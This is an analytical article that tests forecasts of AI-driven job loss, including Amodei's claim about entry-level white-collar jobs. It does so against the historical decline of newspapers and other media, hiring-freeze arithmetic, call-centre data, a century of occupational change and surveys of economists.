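Waiting for more data did not improve the forecasts either, at least until the 2008–09 recession. This table shows when newspaper employment would have halved if the average pace of decline since January 2001 had continued.

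| Forecast made in January | Jobs lost since January 2001 | Predicted date of halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 5% | late 2013 |
| 2004 | 9% | mid-2023 |
| 2006 | 11% | mid-2029 |
| 2008 | 18% | mid-2025 |
| 2009 | 28% | early 2018 |
| 2010 | 37% | spring 2014 |

The 2002 forecast was almost exactly right, but by luck, because the recession had temporarily pushed losses up to what turned out to be the long-run average.

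### The same test on other media industries

Newspapers are a biased test because anyone who picks them already knows they collapsed. The same government counts cover other media industries that faced the internet and the same recessions, so the January 2004 forecast can be repeated for each.

| Industry | Change in jobs, 2001–04 | Forecast change by January 2014 | Actual change by January 2014 |
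|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | −9% | −33% | −50% |
| Magazines | −16% | −53% | −38% |
| Directories and mailing lists | −18% | −57% | −53% |
| Books | −8% | −29% | −25% |
| Radio | −3% | −12% | −21% |
| Television | −7% | −27% | −6% |

The forecasts averaged −35 percent, close to the actual average of −32 percent, but they were poor for individual industries. By early 2004 television had lost 7 percent of its jobs and newspapers 9 percent. Television then stopped shrinking, while newspapers lost nearly half of their remaining jobs. The early job counts were almost no help in predicting this difference. Knowing who paid for each product, and whether those customers could switch to something cheaper, would have helped more.

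ChatGPT is now four years old. Four years after January 2001, newspapers had lost 10 percent of their jobs, so a small loss so far is weak evidence that an occupation exposed to AI is safe. The example of television shows that it is also weak evidence of a coming collapse.

With AI, even the job loss so far is uncertain. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared employment growth across 686 US occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Employment grew by 0.7 percent less in occupations with AI usage one standard deviation higher, but the margin of error runs from 2.2 percent less to 0.8 percent more. If the estimate stayed the same size, it would have to be at least twice as precise to rule out the possibility that employers had turned all the working time saved by AI into job cuts.

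### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

The best-known forecast of AI job loss comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), paraphrasing an interview, reported that he had said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent in the next one to five years. Later coverage often left out the "could". Fortune (2026), for example, described a prediction that the jobs "will be eliminated".

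In the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, jobs halve in one year, and neither music nor newspapers ever lost jobs at close to that rate. Halving in five years, the slowest version, requires a loss of about 13 percent a year. Newspapers lost 12.5 percent a year in 2008 and 2009, during a deep recession in which their advertising revenue collapsed. For even the slowest version to come true, losses would have to continue at about the rate of newspapers' worst two years for five years, across a much larger group of employers, most of which still have their customers.

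US payroll data give a rough idea of progress toward Amodei's forecast. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the employment gap between young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and those in other occupations widened from 15 to 19 percent, so the exposed group's relative employment fell by about 5 percent a year. If it has kept falling at that rate since he made the forecast, it would now have to fall by about 16 percent a year to halve by May 2030. The payroll estimates probably overstate AI's effect, so the decline may have to speed up even more.

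Amodei's unemployment forecast implies more job losses than his forecast for entry-level jobs. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers 2024) reports that professional and managerial jobs made up about 45 percent of US employment in 2024, which is roughly 70 million jobs. This is a far broader group than the one the Burning Glass Institute counts as white-collar. If a quarter of these jobs are entry-level, losing half of that quarter would put nearly 9 million people out of work, in a labor force of roughly 170 million. If none of them found other jobs or stopped looking, unemployment would rise by about 5 percentage points, from 4.2 percent in June 2026 to about 9 percent, just short of Amodei's range. Reaching 20 percent would take about 27 million lost jobs, more than all the entry-level jobs in this calculation.

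Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once. In January 2026, in an essay and at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he repeated his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which moved the deadline to early 2031. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces his later statements. In May he argued that when AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The May 2025 version is the one to check, because restarting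 the five years each time makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption in September 2026. According to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), AI could eliminate up to a fifth of US white-collar jobs in four years. A loss of one fifth would average 5.4 percent a year, close to the average rate at which newspapers lost jobs from 2001 to 2014. On the broad definition of white-collar work, it would be about 14 million jobs, nearly 70 times as many as newspapers lost in those 13 years.

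Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less alarmed. In July 2026 he wrote that the company's research had found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, and that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in those occupations. But unemployment statistics group people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never worked. McCrory's forecast also covers only one year, so he and Amodei could both be right.

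### Why entry-level jobs can halve so quickly

According to Axios, companies would first stop creating jobs and filling vacancies, and only then replace existing workers. A hiring freeze can empty the youngest age group within a few years without any layoffs, because its members get older and nobody takes their place.

In a hypothetical occupation, everyone starts at 22 and retires after 65, and there are 100 workers of each age. It employs 4,400 people, 400 of them aged 22 to 25. The table shows what happens if employers stop hiring or hire half as many people as before.

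| Years since the change | Aged 22–25, no hiring | All ages, no hiring | Aged 22–25, half the hiring | All ages, half the hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4,400 | 400 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 300 | 4,300 | 350 | 4,350 |
| 2 | 200 | 4,200 | 300 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 0 | 4,000 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 0 | 3,900 | 200 | 4,150 |

If hiring stops, the young group halves in two years, while the occupation as a whole takes 22 years to halve. If hiring falls by half, the young group halves in four years and total employment falls by less than 5 percent, or about 1 percent a year. So the five-year version of Amodei's forecast could come true if employers hired half as many beginners for four years, without shedding staff as newspapers did in 2008.

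In general, if employers cut hiring by a fraction c and keep it there, then after t years

share of young jobs lost = c × t/4, for t up to 4

After that, the loss stops at c. Extending the early pace would therefore greatly overstate the eventual loss, whereas the mistake with newspapers was to understate it.

The formula, applied to the payroll data, suggests that employers cut hiring fairly early. A gap of 19 percent after 3.6 years implies that they have been hiring about 21 percent fewer young people for exposed jobs than they otherwise would have. A constant cut of that size would have produced a gap of 14 percent by July 2025, close to the actual 15 percent. A cut that grew steadily from zero would have produced a gap of only 11 percent by then. On this simple model, the gap should level off at around 21 percent unless employers cut hiring further, so if it keeps widening well beyond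 that in 2027, hiring is still getting worse.

The model leaves out people who start at 23 or later and people who quit, both of which make the young group react faster. It also uses age as a stand-in for entry-level work, but a company can give a 24-year-old a senior job or hire a 40-year-old for a junior one.

Job advertisements fall sooner than employment for the same reason. Bertolami (2026), in *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse*, cites figures from the Associated Press and Oxford Economics showing that advertisements for junior software developers have fallen by roughly 40 percent in four years. This is 12 percent a year, almost the pace of Amodei's five-year version. But employment of computing and mathematics graduates aged 22 to 27 has fallen by only 8 percent since 2022. The two figures do not measure the same jobs, because some of those graduates work in other fields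 and some employers advertise less but still hire. Still, a forecast that employment would fall as much as advertisements did would have greatly overstated the loss.

### Call centres at newspapers' early pace

Worldwide call-centre employment has fallen by 5.3 percent since December 2023, or about 2 percent a year. Newspaper employment fell by 1.9 percent a year between January 2002 and January 2007, just before its steepest decline. At 2 percent a year, call-centre employment would take about 35 years to halve.

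There is little reason to trust that figure, because the same method worked poorly for media. Extending the current pace to the end of 2036, 13 years after the peak, gives a loss of 23 percent. The forecasts for the six media industries, which also ended 13 years after their starting date, ranged from 17 percentage points too optimistic for newspapers to 21 points too pessimistic for television. Errors of the same size would put the loss in call centres between 2 and 40 percent. Six related industries in one country are a small sample, so even this range may be too narrow.

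Call centres may do worse than the middle of the range. Their decline was steepest in the latest quarter, while newspapers' losses had slowed after 2001. Call centre employment had also been growing for more than a decade before it began to fall. If it would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, the shortfall is widening by about 4 percent a year, twice the recorded loss. AI is also still improving. But companies still have customers' questions to answer, whereas newspapers lost their advertisers.

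### A century of occupational change

Deming and colleagues provide a wider base rate than music and newspapers alone by tracking each occupation group's share of US employment since 1880. Farming's share fell by 20 to 25 percent per decade for a century, from more than 40 percent of workers in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970. That is a decline of 2 to 3 percent a year, which halves the share every 24 to 31 years. The blue-collar share fell more slowly, taking 50 years to halve from about 40 percent in 1960 to 20 percent in 2010.

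Office work has also declined at a similar pace. Secretaries, administrative assistants, typists and proofreaders held 5.8 percent of US jobs in 1990 and 2.2 percent in 2024, a rate of decline that halves their share every 24 years. The wider group of office and administrative support occupations lost 12 percent of its share of jobs in the decade to 2012 and 22 percent in the next, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

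These are shares of a growing total, so they make the loss of jobs look faster than it was. The share held by retail sales occupations fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2023, from 7.5 to 5.7 percent. But the number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000, only about 9 percent of the roughly ten million that a 7.5 percent share implies.

Deming and colleagues also measure churn, which is the sum of the changes in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. Sales occupations, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Over nearly 150 years, churn was highest between 1940 and 1970 and lowest between 1990 and 2017, when newspapers and record shops shed most of their jobs. People who lost those jobs were therefore looking for work in an unusually stable labour market. If the years after the pandemic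 are included, churn since 2010 is higher than in any period since the 1970s.

Deming and colleagues conclude from this history that any disruption from AI will take many decades, partly because earlier technologies were adopted slowly. Only 3 percent of US homes had electric light in 1899, twenty years after Edison's bulb, and electricity reached half of factory capacity only in the early 1920s. That comparison looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Nearly a quarter of US businesses were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, although few had reorganised work around it, the step that took factories so long. Broad occupational groups also hide fast declines within them. Travel agents could nearly disappear without much effect on a group that includes all sales workers.

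### A median halving time of ten years?

Bertolami, a co-founder of the AI company Clifton AI, finds a much faster pace. In an August 2026 RealClearMarkets article, he measures how long occupations took to shrink by half from their peaks. For "the largest technological disruptions" of recent decades, he puts the median at about ten years. Typical cases took 8 to 13 years, and fast ones, such as photo processing, took one to five. He thinks the occupations most exposed to AI look more like the typical cases than the fast ones so far.

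The article does not list the occupations or explain how he chose them. The word "largest" suggests that he selected them because they had lost most of their jobs, and this biases the result, because only an occupation that has halved has a halving time. Suppose a new technology threatens ten occupations. Three of them halve, after 5, 10 and 15 years, and the other seven never do. The median halving time of those three is ten years. A forecaster might take this to mean that a threatened occupation has an even chance of halving within a decade, but only two of the ten did.

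A fairer sample would include every occupation that looked vulnerable at the start, such as the accounting and inventory clerks whom Autor and Thompson compared. The number of accounting clerks fell only about 1 percent a year and the number of inventory clerks grew, so neither occupation would appear in a list of the largest disruptions.

Another difficulty is that newspaper employment took 22 years to halve from its peak, well outside Bertolami's typical range. He also miscalculates the ratio of new jobs to lost ones. He divides the 25.7 million growth in US payrolls over two decades by the nearly 20 million jobs lost in disrupted sectors, and gets 1.3 new jobs for each one lost. But payroll growth already subtracts the lost jobs, so the ratio on his figures should be about 2.3.

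His ten-year figure is still useful for occupations that do collapse. Even these usually take about a decade to halve, so halving in five years is unusual among the worst cases. But three or four years of data are too few to tell which kind of decline is under way. At its pace in January 2004, newspaper employment would have taken 22 years to halve, slower than his typical range, but it halved in 13.

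| | Period | Change per year | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level white-collar jobs, Amodei's five-year version | 2025–30 | −13% | 5 years |
| Newspaper jobs | 2008–10 | −12.5% | 5 years |
| Bertolami's median disruption | recent decades | −7% | 10 years |
| White-collar jobs, Anthropic scenario | four years | −5% | 12 years |
| Newspaper jobs | 2001–14 | −5% | 13 years |
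| Secretaries and similar jobs, share of US employment | 1990–2024 | −3% | 24 years |
| Farming, share of US employment | 1880–1980 | −2 to −3% | 24 to 31 years |
| Call-centre jobs worldwide | 2023–26 | −2% | 35 years |

### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveyed experts expect slower change than Amodei warned of. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall, in line with an ageing population, in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one). Blockchain News gives the economists' median forecasts as 61 percent in 2030 and 58 percent in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025.

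The average economist in the survey gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, so these forecasts do not come from a belief that AI will stall. The figure is from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the survey. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

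Economists expected much larger losses if that scenario came true. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports their median forecasts for 2030 as 59 percent labor force participation and 6 percent unemployment, with unemployment up from 4 percent. Together these imply that the share of adults with jobs would fall from about 60 to 55.5 percent, or 1.6 percent a year. Newspaper employment fell faster, by 5 percent a year from 2001 to 2014, but the forecast decline covers every kind of work. To produce it, about three in ten American workers would have to be in occupations shrinking at the newspaper rate, with employment elsewhere only keeping up with population and none of the displaced workers finding other jobs.

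The 6 percent unemployment rate also makes the economists' forecast look further from Amodei's than it is, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If everyone who left the labour force in the rapid scenario kept looking instead, unemployment in 2030 would be about 11 percent, just inside Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. Some of those departures are due to ageing, and economists expect participation to fall to 61 percent in any case. Counting only the departures beyond that gives an unemployment rate of about 9 percent.

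HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2030 under rapid AI progress ran from 54.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 62.3 percent at the 90th. The high end is almost no change, while the low end is a fall of 2.7 percent a year, which is about as fast as farming's share declined but affects the whole labour force at once. For 2050 the range is 45.5 to 61.0 percent. The economists disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress would remove only a small part of the uncertainty about jobs.
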